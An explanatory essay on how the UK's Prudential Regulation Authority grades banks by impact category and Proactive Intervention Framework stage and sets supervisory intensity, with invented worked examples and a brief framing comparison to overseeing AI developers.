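# Impact categories and the Proactive Intervention Framework: how the UK grades its banks, and what that suggests for AI oversight

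## The PRA and the two questions it asks about every bank

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, that supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and large investment firms. It began work in April 2013 as part of the regulatory overhaul after the global financial crisis. Prudential supervision means checking that firms are financially sound. A separate body, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

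PRA supervisors give every bank two grades. Its impact category records how much damage it could do to the UK financial system, and its stage in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF) records how close it is to failing. Anyone who oversees the companies that train the most capable AI models has to make similar judgements about how much harm a developer could cause and how near that harm is.

### How a bank fails

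A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Depositors can ask for their money today, while mortgage customers repay over decades. Suppose a bank owns £100 million of assets, mostly loans. Depositors and other lenders supplied £95 million of the money behind those assets, and the owners supplied £5 million. That £5 million is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. If £5 million of loans become worthless, the capital is gone, and any further losses fall on the depositors and other lenders. So little capital is normal. The bank's assets are twenty times its capital, the same multiple David Bailey gave for the UK banking system as a whole in *Building a banking regime for the future*, a Bank of England speech of April 2026.

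A bank can also fail without making any bad loans. Suppose depositors panic, as those of the mortgage lender Northern Rock did in 2007, and withdraw £20 million in a week. The bank has £10 million in cash and government bonds. It must raise the other £10 million by selling loans, and buyers who know it is in a hurry offer 80p in the pound. It therefore sells loans it valued at £12.5 million, and the £2.5 million loss wipes out half its capital. Depositors who had stayed calm now have a good reason to leave. The Bank of England's *The PRA's approach to banking supervision* (2012) begins its economic case for regulation with the point that even a solvent bank, one whose assets exceed its debts, can suffer a run. One bank's failure can then bring down others, because banks lend to each other and because customers begin to doubt any bank with a similar business.

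Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. Banks protect it by holding a buffer of cash and assets that sell easily even in bad markets. To judge the size of that buffer, the PRA starts with the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, an international measure that compares the buffer with the cash a bank would lose in 30 days of stress. Banks may run the buffer down in a crisis and rebuild it afterwards, and they can borrow from the Bank of England against collateral.

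Capital has to be measured against the risk of a bank's assets as well as their size, because £100 million of government bonds is much safer than £100 million of business loans. Regulators therefore multiply each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The same bank has £10 million in cash and bonds, £60 million in mortgages and £30 million in business loans. With illustrative weights of 0%, 35% and 100%, its risk-weighted assets are £51 million. If all its capital is of the highest quality, meaning ordinary shares and reserves (Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1), its CET1 ratio is 5 divided by 51, or 9.8%. The weights can be wrong, and the PRA is openly sceptical of the internal models that some banks use to calculate their own requirements. It also applies a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires major banks to hold capital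 of at least 3.25% of their exposures, excluding certain claims on central banks.

A bank must meet a minimum capital requirement at all times. Part of this minimum comes from international rules, and the PRA sets the rest for that bank's particular risks. Above the minimum are buffers, which a bank may use under stress. If it uses the public "combined buffer", its dividends and bonuses are automatically restricted, but if it uses the confidential "PRA buffer", supervisors decide how to respond.

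Deposit insurance is aimed directly at bank runs. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) repays eligible depositors up to a limit when a bank fails, and the authorities aim to pay most of them within seven days. Customers who trust that promise have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. But as the Bank of England acknowledged in 2012, depositors and managers who expect a rescue worry less about risk. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is one of the main reasons a country with deposit insurance also needs a prudential regulator.

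Resolution is the Bank of England's legal process for handling a failing bank. Its aim is to maintain services essential to customers and the economy, such as payments and access to deposits, and to make the bank's investors bear the losses. In a bail-in, the Bank of England writes down the claims of shareholders and creditors, or converts debt into shares, so that the bank's own funders rebuild its capital. In a transfer, it moves the business to a private buyer or a temporary "bridge bank". For most small banks, it plans a modified insolvency, in which the FSCS pays depositors or a liquidator moves their accounts elsewhere, and the rest of the firm is wound up. The Bank of England chooses a preferred strategy for each firm while the firm is still healthy, except for credit unions, which no special regime covered in 2023.

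### An objective that allows for failure

Parliament gave the PRA the general objective of promoting the safety and soundness of the firms it regulates. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA must pursue this mainly by seeking to prevent the way firms do business from harming the stability of the UK financial system, and to limit the harm if one fails. A further objective is to protect insurance policyholders. Competition between firms and, since 2023, the competitiveness and growth of the UK economy are secondary objectives.

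The wording allows for banks to fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), in the current edition of its approach to banking supervision, rules out a "zero-failure regime" because firms should face market discipline and because rescuing insolvent banks encourages future managers to take excessive risks. The PRA still supervises banks rather than relying on resolution alone. Even an orderly failure has costs, and the Bank of England conceded in 2012 that nobody can be certain in advance whether a given firm can fail without damaging the system. Every firm must therefore have some resilience. It must also meet the Threshold Conditions, the legal minimum for keeping its permission to operate, which include prudent conduct, adequate resources and fit management.

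This makes the PRA's own performance hard to judge. A bank's collapse may be evidence of poor supervision, or it may be the system working as Parliament intended. The PRA has to investigate events that point to regulatory failure, but it does not accept that a firm's failure proves that regulation failed.

The PRA's daily supervision has followed three principles since the start: it is judgement-based, forward-looking and focused on key risks. The case for judgement in 2012 was that detailed rules alone would not keep a complex financial system safe, and that nobody can write rules for risks they cannot foresee. Supervisors look ahead at risks that could plausibly arise and try to step in early. They put most of their effort into the firms and issues that could do most harm to stability.

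Supervisors' judgement can be wrong, and the PRA admits that hindsight will sometimes show this. As a safeguard, senior staff take part in major decisions, and people who do not supervise a firm review the strategy for it. Supervisors listen to a firm's board, but the PRA warns firms in its 2023 document not to treat the relationship "as a negotiation".

### Damage and nearness to failure

In November 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) put the number of firms it regulates at around 1,292. The number changes as firms come and go, and the PRA's *Which firms does the PRA regulate?* rounds it to 1,300. These firms vary widely in size. When the Bank of England counted the deposit-takers that the new regulator would inherit, it found some 330 banks, 50 building societies and 600 credit unions. A handful were very large global institutions, while most of the credit unions served a single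 locality.

No supervisor could give all these firms the same attention, or would gain anything by trying, so the PRA uses the two grades to help decide how much each one gets. It has used four impact categories since 2023, down from five, and Category 1 holds the firms that could do the most damage. The PIF has five stages, from Stage 1, the safest, to Stage 5, for a firm in resolution or being wound up. One grade would not be enough, because a firm can have a high impact and a low risk of failure, or the reverse.

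| | Category 1: could cause very significant disruption | Category 4: almost no capacity to disrupt the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1: safest** | Supervisors watch closely all year, though nothing is wrong, and the Bank of England keeps a resolution plan ready | Supervisors check the firm's data and otherwise make little contact |
| **Stage 4: one step short of resolution or winding up** | Senior officials across the authorities press for recovery and prepare a bail-in or transfer | Supervisors press for a fix or an orderly exit, and the FSCS prepares to pay depositors |

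Multiplying the two judgements into a single score would hide what kind of supervision each firm needs. Suppose the failure of a very large, safe bank would cost the economy £100 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year, while a tiny lender's failure would cost £200 million and has a one in two chance. The expected cost is £100 million in both cases, so the two firms would get the same score. But the large bank needs a patient programme of reviews and stress tests that may find nothing for years, while the tiny lender needs a few weeks of intensive work, much of it spent making sure that its customer records are good enough for the FSCS to pay people quickly.

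The PRA reviews a firm's category once a year, but a firm's stage can change whenever supervisors learn something new about the firm's health. The PRA deliberately does not consider size when assigning a stage. According to the 2023 document, the PIF "is not sensitive to a firm's potential impact or resolvability".

The impact category covers more than the damage a bank could do by failing, because a large bank can also hurt the system by coming under stress, or through the way it does business even while solvent. Besides the two grades, the PRA's supervision takes into account its own legal duties, the complexity of the business, and resolvability, which is how confident the authorities are that they could handle the firm's failure in an orderly way.

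### The risk element framework

Supervisors reach these judgements using the PRA's risk element framework, which has nine elements. In the 2023 version, the first three make up gross risk, the danger a firm poses before supervisors take its defences into account. They are the firm's potential impact, the external context (the economy, markets, politics and the state of its sector) and business risk. To assess business risk, supervisors work out how the firm makes its money, what risks it takes to do so and how it funds itself. They compare it with its peers to spot outliers. For the firms that matter most, they also test whether management's forecasts are plausible.

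The other six elements are mitigating factors, which offset gross risk: management and governance, risk management and controls, capital, liquidity, operational resilience, and resolvability. When supervisors assess management and governance, they care more about whether people inside the firm challenge accepted practice than about whether the firm has any "right" culture. Operational resilience is the firm's ability to keep important services running, or restore them, when systems break down. The risk that remains after the mitigating factors is the firm's net risk to the PRA's objectives.

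Seven of the nine elements on the list, from external context to operational resilience, are used to judge how close a firm is to failure. The other two, potential impact at the start of the list and resolvability at the end, concern the damage its failure would do. Resolvability counts as a mitigating factor because a good resolution plan makes a collapse less harmful, but the plan does not make the bank any healthier, so a bank with an excellent plan could still be at Stage 4.

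### The approach documents

Most of this comes from the PRA's "approach document", its public guide to how it supervises banks. After a first sketch in May 2011, the Bank of England and the outgoing regulator, the Financial Services Authority, published a full version in October 2012. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2013) issued an edition in April 2013, when it took up its powers. Andrew Bailey (2014), then head of the PRA, announced another in June 2014 and promised updates "at least annually", but the next editions listed by the PRA and by lawyers who follow it date from March 2016 and October 2018, and the current one from July 2023. The changes were mostly additions to a stable core. Regulation Tomorrow (2016) noted that the 2016 edition added text on resolvability, stress testing and the personal responsibilities of senior managers. By 2023, operational resilience had been added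 to the risk framework, which had eight elements in 2012.

No newer edition seems to have appeared. In June 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's web page for the documents, *PRA's approach to supervision of the banking and insurance sectors*, still gave 31 July 2023 as its last update, and the latest publications on the PRA's home page in November 2026 did not include a replacement. Practice has changed a little, though. For 2026, the PRA announced a move from an annual to a two-year supervisory cycle. *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) reports that Katharine Braddick, who became the PRA's chief in July 2026, has since named resilience, growth, innovation and transparency as the priorities for the next ten years.

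## Placing a bank in an impact category

The PRA first calculates a score from the bank's regulatory returns, the standard reports on assets, deposits and lending that every bank must submit, and uses it to choose a provisional impact category. The bank's supervisors then compare that category with what they know about the business, including anything the figures leave out, and decide the final one. The PRA tells the bank its category, which gives the bank a broad idea of how much contact to expect, and repeats the process a year later.

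In 2012 the Bank of England called the output of the score a "suggested" categorisation, and since 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has called it "indicated". Under either wording, supervisors make the final decision. The PRA does not publish the weights in the score, so a bank can learn its category but cannot reproduce the calculation.

The PRA has been more open about a similar exercise, identifying "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs), which are banks whose failure would hurt the domestic economy. It scores banks using set indicators and weights. *PRA amends approach to identifying O-SIIs* (Financial Institutions News, 2022) reports that in November 2022 the PRA dropped the European Banking Authority's scoring method, changed some of the indicators and weights in its own, and published that year's list of designated firms. The PRA could presumably be as open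 about impact categories.

### What the supervisors look for

The category definitions use four characteristics: size, interconnectedness, complexity and business type. Size is the easiest to measure. Interconnectedness is how much other financial firms have lent to the bank or otherwise depend on it. A complex bank, with many subsidiaries and products and operations in many countries, is harder to take apart when it fails. Business type matters because some services are more important to the economy than others. In 2012 the Bank of England listed the critical ones as payments, settlement and clearing; retail banking; corporate banking; borrowing and lending within the financial system; investment banking; and custody, which means looking after securities for their owners.

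Supervisors also consider substitutability, or how easily customers could get the same service elsewhere. A bank's failure does less damage if a dozen rivals could take on its customers within days. But those rivals may be short of capital in a bad year, so the PRA also considers stressed conditions. The Bank of England thought that lending to small and medium-sized companies, for example, was hard to replace because these companies cannot easily borrow from the capital markets.

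A bank's failure can spread through losses on loans between banks, through a hurried sale of assets that pushes down the price of similar assets other banks hold, and through claims on the deposit insurance fund, which the rest of the industry has to pay for. A solvent bank can also do harm if it competes so aggressively that its rivals take more risk to keep up, or if its computer systems break down too often. Both problems are hard to see on a balance sheet, which is a good reason to look beyond the score.

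The assessment in the 2012 plan would help set the amount of supervision and show supervisors which critical services a firm provides, so that they knew where to look for trouble. A good categorisation should therefore identify the bank's important services as well as assign it a number.

### From five categories to four

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) used five categories from its start in 2013, still had five in its 2018/19 business plan, and moved to four in January 2023. The table matches the two scales by the wording of their definitions.

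| A firm's capacity to disrupt the UK financial system | Five categories, 2013 to 2022 | Four categories, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very significant, and through that the wider economy | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Some, and through that the wider economy | Category 2 | Category 2 |
| Minor | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| Very little individually | Category 4 | No separate category |
| Almost none individually | Category 5 | Category 4 |

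The definitions of the top three categories barely changed. Only Categories 1 and 2 mention damage to the wider economy, so the step between Categories 2 and 3 matters more than the change in wording from "some" to "minor" disruption suggests. A Category 2 firm could hurt businesses and households outside finance by failing or operating unsafely. The Category 3 definition mentions only minor disruption within the financial system, with a warning about trouble across a whole sector.

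At the bottom of the scale, the PRA seems to have merged the old Categories 4 and 5. The new Category 4 takes the phrase "almost no capacity" from the old Category 5. Its warning about difficulties across a whole sector comes from the old Category 4, where the wording was firmer. There, such difficulties "have the potential" to cause disruption, while in the old Category 5 they only "may have" it. The phrase "very little capacity" no longer appears.

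The wording doesn't show where each firm went, though. The PRA could have decided that some firms with "very little" capacity were capable of "minor" disruption, and moved them up to Category 3. It also changed how it categorised firms when it changed the number of categories, so a bank could have moved without any change in its business. The meaning of Category 4 depends on a document's date, because it was the second-lowest grade in 2018 and has been the lowest since 2023. The 2012 definitions also covered insurers, which were graded partly by how many policyholders they could harm. Since 2023 the four categories in the banking document have covered only deposit-takers and large investment firms, and insurers have their own document.

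The PRA does not appear to have published a reason for choosing four categories. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, two PRA directors, Bailey and Woods (2023), announced the change to bank chief executives on 10 January 2023, describing it only as part of a continuing effort to strengthen supervision. The PRA's annual report for 2022/23 comes closest to an explanation. It lists the change among steps to make the PRA's use of staff more flexible and more closely matched to risk, alongside a new team that the PRA could send to whichever firm or problem needed help. In July 2023 Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, added that the updated frameworks could better accommodate current risks. The PRA may also have found that the distinction between "very little" and "almost no" capacity made too little difference to what supervisors did, but it has not said so.

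In 2012 the Bank of England also said that the PRA intended to publish in its annual report the number of firms in each category. The matching paragraph of the 2023 document omits this. Comparing counts from just before and just after January 2023 would be the simplest way to find out where the old Category 4 firms were placed.

### Two banks with £8 billion of assets

The example below shows how the score and the review together determine a bank's category. The banks, weights, scores and boundaries are invented, but the categories are those in use since 2023.

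Ashdale Bank has £8 billion of assets: £6 billion of mortgages, £1 billion of loans to small businesses, and £1 billion of cash and government bonds. Almost all its funding comes from savers. Birchley Bank is the same size and has a similar balance sheet. Suppose the PRA scores each bank from 0 to 100 on four measures and takes a weighted average. An average below 10 indicates Category 4, at least 10 but below 30 indicates Category 3, at least 30 but below 60 indicates Category 2, and 60 or more indicates Category 1.

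| Measure | Weight | Ashdale | Birchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40% | 15 | 15 |
| Interconnectedness | 25% | 10 | 14 |
| Complexity | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Business type | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| **Weighted total** | | **12.75** | **13.75** |

Both banks come out in Category 3, and Ashdale's supervisors find no reason to change its category. If Ashdale failed, dozens of other banks would take on its savers, and borrowers would go on repaying whoever bought their mortgages. Some of its small-business customers might struggle to find another lender, but there are too few of them to harm the wider economy.

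Forty smaller banks and payment companies, with three million account holders between them, cannot connect directly to one of the country's payment systems, so they send their payments through Birchley. Birchley's supervisors know this, though its returns barely show it. Billions of pounds pass through the bank every day, but nearly all of it has left by the evening, so its quarter-end balance sheet looks like an ordinary mortgage lender's.

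The supervisors then ask who could replace Birchley. Two other banks sell the same service, and each needs about four months to connect a new client. One client could switch without much trouble, but forty could not all switch in the same week. If Birchley stopped operating on a Thursday, many of the three million account holders would not receive their wages on the Friday, and some would miss rent or mortgage payments. Because this harm would reach well beyond the financial system, the supervisors move Birchley up to Category 2.

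Better weights would not have solved the problem. Both banks score between 10 and 15 on every measure, so any weighted average also falls in that range and puts them in Category 3. The calculation had no information about the payments business. For any formula to reflect that business, the PRA would have to collect a new figure, such as the number of firms that rely on a bank for access to payments.

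The review adds uncertainty, because another team might believe that the two rival providers could connect clients in a fortnight if the authorities pressed them, and leave Birchley in Category 3. The words "some" and "minor" are too vague to settle the disagreement. People outside the PRA cannot check the decision because they don't have the weights or the supervisors' reasons.

### Fixed size lines in UK rules

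The UK authorities also use published numerical thresholds to decide which banks have to follow a given rule.

One such number helps define which banks can use the small domestic deposit taker (SDDT) regime. The regime has simpler requirements, on the view that banks that are neither systemically important nor internationally active do not need the full set of international rules. To qualify, a bank's total assets must average no more than £20 billion over three years, according to Forvis Mazars' *Small Domestic Deposit Takers (SDDT) Regime*, a guide by an accounting and consulting firm. At least 75% of its credit exposures must be in the UK at all times, and at least 85% on average over three years. It may do only limited trading. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) *The Strong and Simple Framework* (2026) set out the final capital rules for these banks in January 2026. *The PRA’s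 methodologies for setting Pillar 2 capital for SDDTs* (2026) is the policy for setting their individual capital requirements, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Even here the Prudential Regulation Authority has some room for judgement. A bank that meets the tests becomes an SDDT through a rule modification that the regulator offers it, not automatically. One test requires any parent company to be British, which rules out the UK subsidiaries of foreign groups. But the regulator is prepared to treat such a subsidiary like the others if it meets the remaining conditions, and is likely to do so if the whole group has assets of no more than £20 billion.

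A much higher threshold determines which banks must report to the PRA on how ready they are for resolution, or orderly failure, and publish a summary. Until the end of March 2026, this duty applied to UK banks and building societies with retail deposits of at least £50 billion. An amendment to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2026) raised the figure to £100 billion from 1 April, based on deposits at the date of a bank's last annual accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Amendments to Resolution Assessment threshold and Recovery Plans review frequency* (2026) explains that the PRA wanted to cover only the very largest firms, in keeping with the risks their failure would pose, and that all respondents to the consultation supported the idea. Reuters' *Bank of England raises threshold for lenders to make resolution plans* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's view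 that a resolution regime should be "responsive and proportionate" as well as robust.

A bank with £70 billion of retail deposits therefore left this reporting regime on 1 April 2026, although it was no safer and no less important to its customers than the day before. The authorities had changed their minds about which banks were worth the cost of the requirement. They are entitled to do that, and publishing the threshold at least lets everyone see the change.

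Thresholds set in pounds also go out of date. Suppose the economy grows by 4% a year, including inflation. A bank with £34 billion of deposits that grows at the same rate will have about £50 billion after ten years, and will cross a £50 billion threshold without becoming any more important. For this reason, the Bank of England has raised the range of total assets it uses to indicate which banks must issue extra debt that it can convert into capital in a bail-in. *Bank of England updates MREL requirements for financial firms* (2025) gives the new range as £25 billion to £40 billion from January 2026, reflecting growth in the cash value of the economy since 2016.

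A fixed threshold is easier to use than an impact category. A bank can measure itself against the rule and plan ahead, and two banks with the same figures get the same result. But size alone doesn't distinguish Ashdale from Birchley. Both are well below £20 billion of assets and £100 billion of retail deposits, and neither measure reflects the three million people who depend on Birchley for their wages. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said in its 2016 approach document that it judged proportionality by the threat a firm poses to the PRA's objectives. Size is an easy way to estimate that threat, and for an ordinary lender the estimate is often reasonable.

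### How sorting goes wrong

Birchley's size understates its importance. Size can also overstate a bank's importance, which is less dangerous but still wasteful. A £30 billion lender with plain mortgages, ordinary savers and plenty of competitors may score highly because it is big, and then take up supervisors' time that a smaller, less replaceable firm needs more.

The PRA's scores also depend on figures from banks' own returns, which may be wrong. Bailey and Woods told chief executives in 2023 that outside reviews had repeatedly found weaknesses in how banks produced these returns, including poor controls over data and weak governance. A bank that reports its loans to other financial firms under the wrong heading will get the wrong score for interconnectedness, and a supervisor who relies on the same return may not notice.

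Fast growth is another problem, because the PRA reviews categories only once a year. If Ashdale grows by 60% a year, its £8 billion of assets will be £12.8 billion by the next review and £20.5 billion by the one after that. Between reviews, its supervisors will see new returns and can ask questions, but they may be working from a category set when the bank was much smaller.

A three-year average reacts even more slowly. At the end of the second year Ashdale has passed £20 billion, but the average of £8 billion, £12.8 billion and £20.5 billion is only £13.8 billion. A year later the average reaches £22 billion, but by then the bank has £32.8 billion, over 60% above the limit. Averaging stops a bank that hovers around £20 billion from moving in and out of the regime every few months, but it lags most for banks whose size is changing quickly. The £100 billion deposit line uses a single date,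 so it picks up growth sooner, but a bank close to the line can try to keep its deposits down on that date.

Banks can also respond to a threshold by staying under it. For example, a bank with average assets of exactly £20 billion, the limit for its category, might have to spend £12 million a year on extra staff, systems and capital if it went over, and earn £6 million a year from each additional £1 billion of lending. It would lose £6 million a year overall by growing to £21 billion, break even at £22 billion, and gain only beyond that. Its sensible choices are to stop at £20 billion or to grow well past it, perhaps by buying a competitor. If many banks face the same costs and returns, they will bunch just below the threshold, and few will be just above it.

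A bank can also change how it funds itself to stay below a threshold. One with £98 billion of retail deposits could fund new lending by borrowing from other financial firms instead of from savers. It would stay below £100 billion of retail deposits while becoming bigger, more interconnected and more dependent on lenders who may withdraw quickly in a crisis. These examples show that the incentive exists, but they are not evidence that UK banks have acted on it.

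Impact categories are harder to exploit because a bank that does not know the weights cannot aim for a score just below a boundary, and its supervisors can move it to a higher category anyway. Preventing banks from aiming for a score is probably the best argument for keeping the weights private, but privacy also means that a bank cannot check its score if it suspects a mistake.

The hardest problem is that small firms can fail together. The PRA warns in its definitions of Categories 3 and 4 that difficulties across a whole sector could cause disruption, as it did for Categories 3, 4 and 5 under the five-category system it used until 2023. But it scores firms one at a time, so the warning does not change any single firm's grade. Suppose 100 small lenders that belong in Category 4 each have £500 million of assets. Together they have £50 billion, as much as a substantial bank, but each would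 still be graded Category 4.

How much this matters depends on whether the lenders share the same risks. Suppose each of the 100 lenders has a 2% chance of failing this year. If their failures are independent, two will fail on average, and the chance of ten or more failing is about one in 29,000. Now suppose they all lend to the same kind of property developer. In 19 years out of 20 the property market holds up, and each lender has about a 0.5% chance of failing. In the other year the market crashes, and the chance rises to 30%. Each lender's average chance of failing is still about 2%, so a lender examined on its own looks as risky as before. But a crash would bring down about 30 of them, and the chance of ten or more failures in a year is now about one in 20.

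Thirty failures at once would do more damage than thirty spread over fifteen years, because developers would lose most of their lenders in the same month, liquidators would all be selling similar half-finished buildings, and the surviving banks would have to pay for the claims on the deposit insurance fund. To anticipate this, supervisors have to track one risk across many firms. Woods reported in 2023 that the PRA was doing more of this work.

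## Setting the amount of supervision from the category

Once a bank has an impact category, its supervisors know roughly how much time to give it. Supervisory intensity means the staff time, meetings, reviews and data demands involved in supervising one firm. The PRA carries out its basic checks, which it calls "core assurance", more often and in more depth at firms that could do more damage. The category also affects the seniority of the people who review the supervisors' conclusions and whether the firm gets its own letter.

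The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses a bank's category only as a starting point for deciding how much supervision it gets. In its 2023 approach document, the PRA calls its supervision "not formulaic", and it does not publish a schedule, such as four reviews a year for every Category 2 bank. A bank that is close to failing gets extra attention whatever its category.

### From close study to automatic alerts

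Ashdale and Birchley, the two invented banks with £8 billion of assets, fell into Categories 3 and 2 respectively, so supervisors would analyse their business models differently. They might compare Ashdale's profit margins and funding with those of other mortgage lenders, and stop if nothing stood out. At firms that pose a greater risk to the system, supervisors also examine what drives profits and what targets managers are pursuing, and project for themselves whether the firm can achieve its business and capital plans. That projection helps them decide how much capital the firm needs. If they believe no safeguard would reduce a serious risk enough, they expect the firm to change its plans.

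Supervisors and the PRA's risk specialists also visit banks, where they might spend time on the trading desk or study how the bank values its assets, interviewing staff, reading internal documents and running tests. Supervisors can also order a skilled person report, which is a review by an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The PRA orders these reports for firms in every category and uses them more than it used to, especially at its most significant firms. The Act also requires the PRA to meet, at least once a year, the external auditors of each bank that matters to UK financial stability.

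Most firms in Category 4, the lowest of the four grades in use since 2023, are credit unions, which the PRA supervises as a portfolio. Software analyses their regulatory returns and sends an alert when one looks unusual. In general, supervisors examine a credit union individually only after an alert, when they learn of a problem in some other way, or when it asks for something, such as permission to expand. The smaller ones have no named supervisor and contact the PRA through a central enquiries service. They have no fixed programme of visits, though the PRA can visit at any time.

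Supervising through alerts based on firms' returns is cheap, and it is probably enough for a credit union with a few thousand members. But an alert can pick up only what appears in a return, and a dishonest manager or a badly designed computer system may not show up there until money is missing. The PRA supervises credit unions more intensively if their failure could spread to other firms, for example because they hold uninsured deposits. It also studies trends across the whole sector, in case many fail together, as several small UK banks did in the 1990s.

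### The meeting and the letter

The PRA brings its work on each firm together in a Periodic Summary Meeting (PSM). The firm's day-to-day supervisors present their view of its main risks to a panel of senior colleagues, who agree what the supervisors will do next and what the firm must put right. Risk specialists and independent advisers also review the plan. In 2015, according to a blog post by Bank of England researchers Bholat and Brookes, the panel also decided the bank's impact category and its stage in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF).

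For firms in the higher categories, the assessment may go further up, to the Prudential Regulation Committee, which makes the key supervisory decisions about the largest firms. The Governor of the Bank of England chairs it, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints at least six of its members. A committee like this can easily discuss a handful of banks in depth, but not hundreds.

The PSM is internal, so the firm learns the outcome from a letter. Most firms get an individual letter setting out the PRA's biggest concerns and the action it requires. Firms with the lowest potential impact get a standard letter about issues common to their peer group, unless supervisors have found something specific to the firm.

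Suppose Birchley's supervisors discover that its board has never decided how long its payments service could be down before the harm became intolerable. In its letter, the PRA would require Birchley to set a limit at board level, improve its plans for an outage and make a named senior manager responsible. The PRA would also tell the board when and how it would check the work, and might ask how success or failure would affect that manager's pay. If Birchley were in the lowest category and its supervisors had not looked closely enough to find the gap, it might get only a general paragraph about operational resilience.

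PSM letters are confidential, but Bank of England staff have studied them. In *Sending firm messages*, Bholat, Brookes and colleagues (2017) asked whether supervisors wrote differently to different kinds of bank. They measured 25 features of the letters' language, including complexity, formality, sentiment and how directly supervisors told the bank to act. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

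The researchers trained each of the 2,000 trees on a random sample of the letters. Each branch split the letters by whichever of a few randomly chosen features best separated the two groups of banks. For example, a tree might split first on whether the greeting was handwritten, and then on whether the letter was longer than 1,500 words. The researchers tested each tree on letters outside its sample and took a majority vote. They repeated the process 100 times, and the model was typically about 90% accurate.

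The PRA still had five impact categories at the time. The researchers compared letters to Category 1 banks with letters to those in Categories 2 to 4, and left out Category 5, which consisted largely of credit unions. Category 1 banks got longer and more personal letters, often with a handwritten greeting to a named person. They also compared letters to banks at PIF Stages 1 and 2 with letters to those at Stages 3 and 4, and found that the banks closest to failure got letters full of language about risk. The PRA does not routinely tell a bank its stage, but the tone of its letter may indicate it.

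The 90% figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the letters went to each group. If one letter in ten went to a Category 1 bank, always guessing "not Category 1" would also be right 90% of the time. Still, the differences in length and tone suggest that the grades affected what supervisors did, at least in their letters. The letters also clearly changed after the financial crisis. The PRA's letters from 2014 and 2015 were more directive and looked further ahead than those written before 2007 by the previous regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and many more of their section headings were specific to the bank. These findings don't show that the banks did what supervisors asked.

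Firms' own opinions also vary slightly with their category. The PRA surveyed them in August and September 2025, including all credit unions for the first time. A little over half responded, though the two published accounts give slightly different numbers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Results of the firm feedback survey 2025* (2026) reports responses from 439 of 814 firms or groups, while an appendix to the annual report by the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) reports 438 responses from 836 firms.

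Firms in Categories 1 and 2 were more likely than those in Categories 3 and 4 to feel that the PRA understood their business and explained their risks well. The lower-impact firms were positive about how it handled data requests. The PRA described the overall difference as small. The share of respondents who agreed that they had adequate access to the right people at the PRA fell from 95.4% in 2024 to 90.9%. The addition of several hundred credit unions, many without a named supervisor, may explain part of the fall, because scores across the survey were closer to the previous year's when the PRA excluded them.

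The survey is a fair test of whether firms understand what the PRA wants from them. Its results are weak evidence about whether supervision works, since a bank may like its supervisors because they ask few difficult questions.

### From one year to two

PSMs used to take place every year, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had already moved some firms to a two-year cycle by the start of 2026. On 15 January 2026, PRA directors Charlotte Gerken and Laura Wallis told bank chief executives in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (2026) that the remaining firms would begin to do the same. The PRA announced that larger firms would start to move from 1 March.

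Gerken and Wallis argued that supervisors' plans for a firm often run for longer than a year, and that the two-year cycle had worked well for the firms already on it. They said fewer meetings would give firms and supervisors more time to find and fix the main risks. The change would also reduce the burden of regulation, in line with the PRA's secondary objective on competitiveness and growth. Banks had not made this one of their main demands, however. *Banco de Inglaterra reduce a dos años la supervisión de grandes bancos*, a Reuters report by White and Seers, cites two sources who said the idea was the central bank's own. Robert Dedman, a lawyer and former PRA official, told White and Seers that senior managers could better spend the time they used preparing for annual meetings on running the business.

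Suppose 100 firms leave the annual cycle and each PSM takes a total of 30 working days of PRA staff time. The PRA would hold 50 fewer meetings a year and save 1,500 working days, roughly the time of seven full-time staff. If those seven people spent the year inspecting loan books, supervision might well improve. If the PRA instead cut seven posts, it would do fewer formal reviews and have no more staff for its other work.

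The obvious risk of a longer cycle is that problems will go unnoticed for longer. A problem that appears at a random point in the cycle will arise an average of six months before the next meeting if meetings are annual, and twelve months before if they are two-yearly. Supervisors should find most problems sooner, through returns and ordinary meetings. Suppose this routine work finds four problems in five, after a month on average, and the rest are found at the PSM. The average delay then rises from 2 months to 3.2 when the cycle lengthens. If routine work finds only two in five, the average rises from 4 months to 7.6. The longer cycle therefore adds little delay where supervisors watch a bank closely between meetings, but much more where they don't.

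Firms will hear the PRA's full opinion of them less often, though the PRA has promised to keep discussing important matters regularly with the larger firms and to hold extra meetings when needed. Vixio, which sells regulatory information, warned that firms would have fewer chances to learn of emerging concerns and would need to spot risks themselves. Some firms in the 2025 survey had asked for faster feedback.

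Other routine checks are becoming less frequent too. The Bank of England announced that, from 1 April 2026, banks in the simpler regime for small domestic deposit takers would have to review their recovery plans every two years instead of every year. A recovery plan sets out the steps a firm would take to restore its finances under stress. If a small bank's PSM and recovery plan review fall in the same year, it will have neither the following year.

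Once every firm has moved, the standard gap between PSMs will be two years for both Category 1 and Category 3 banks. A bank's category will still affect how much work goes into each meeting and, more importantly, what supervisors do between meetings.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock is the best-known British case of a high-impact bank that got very little attention from its supervisor, the FSA. The mortgage lender's assets grew from about £16 billion in 1997 to £101 billion in 2006, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The run on the Rock* (2008). The bank paid for most of that growth by borrowing in financial markets. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it could no longer fund itself, and the run began in September.

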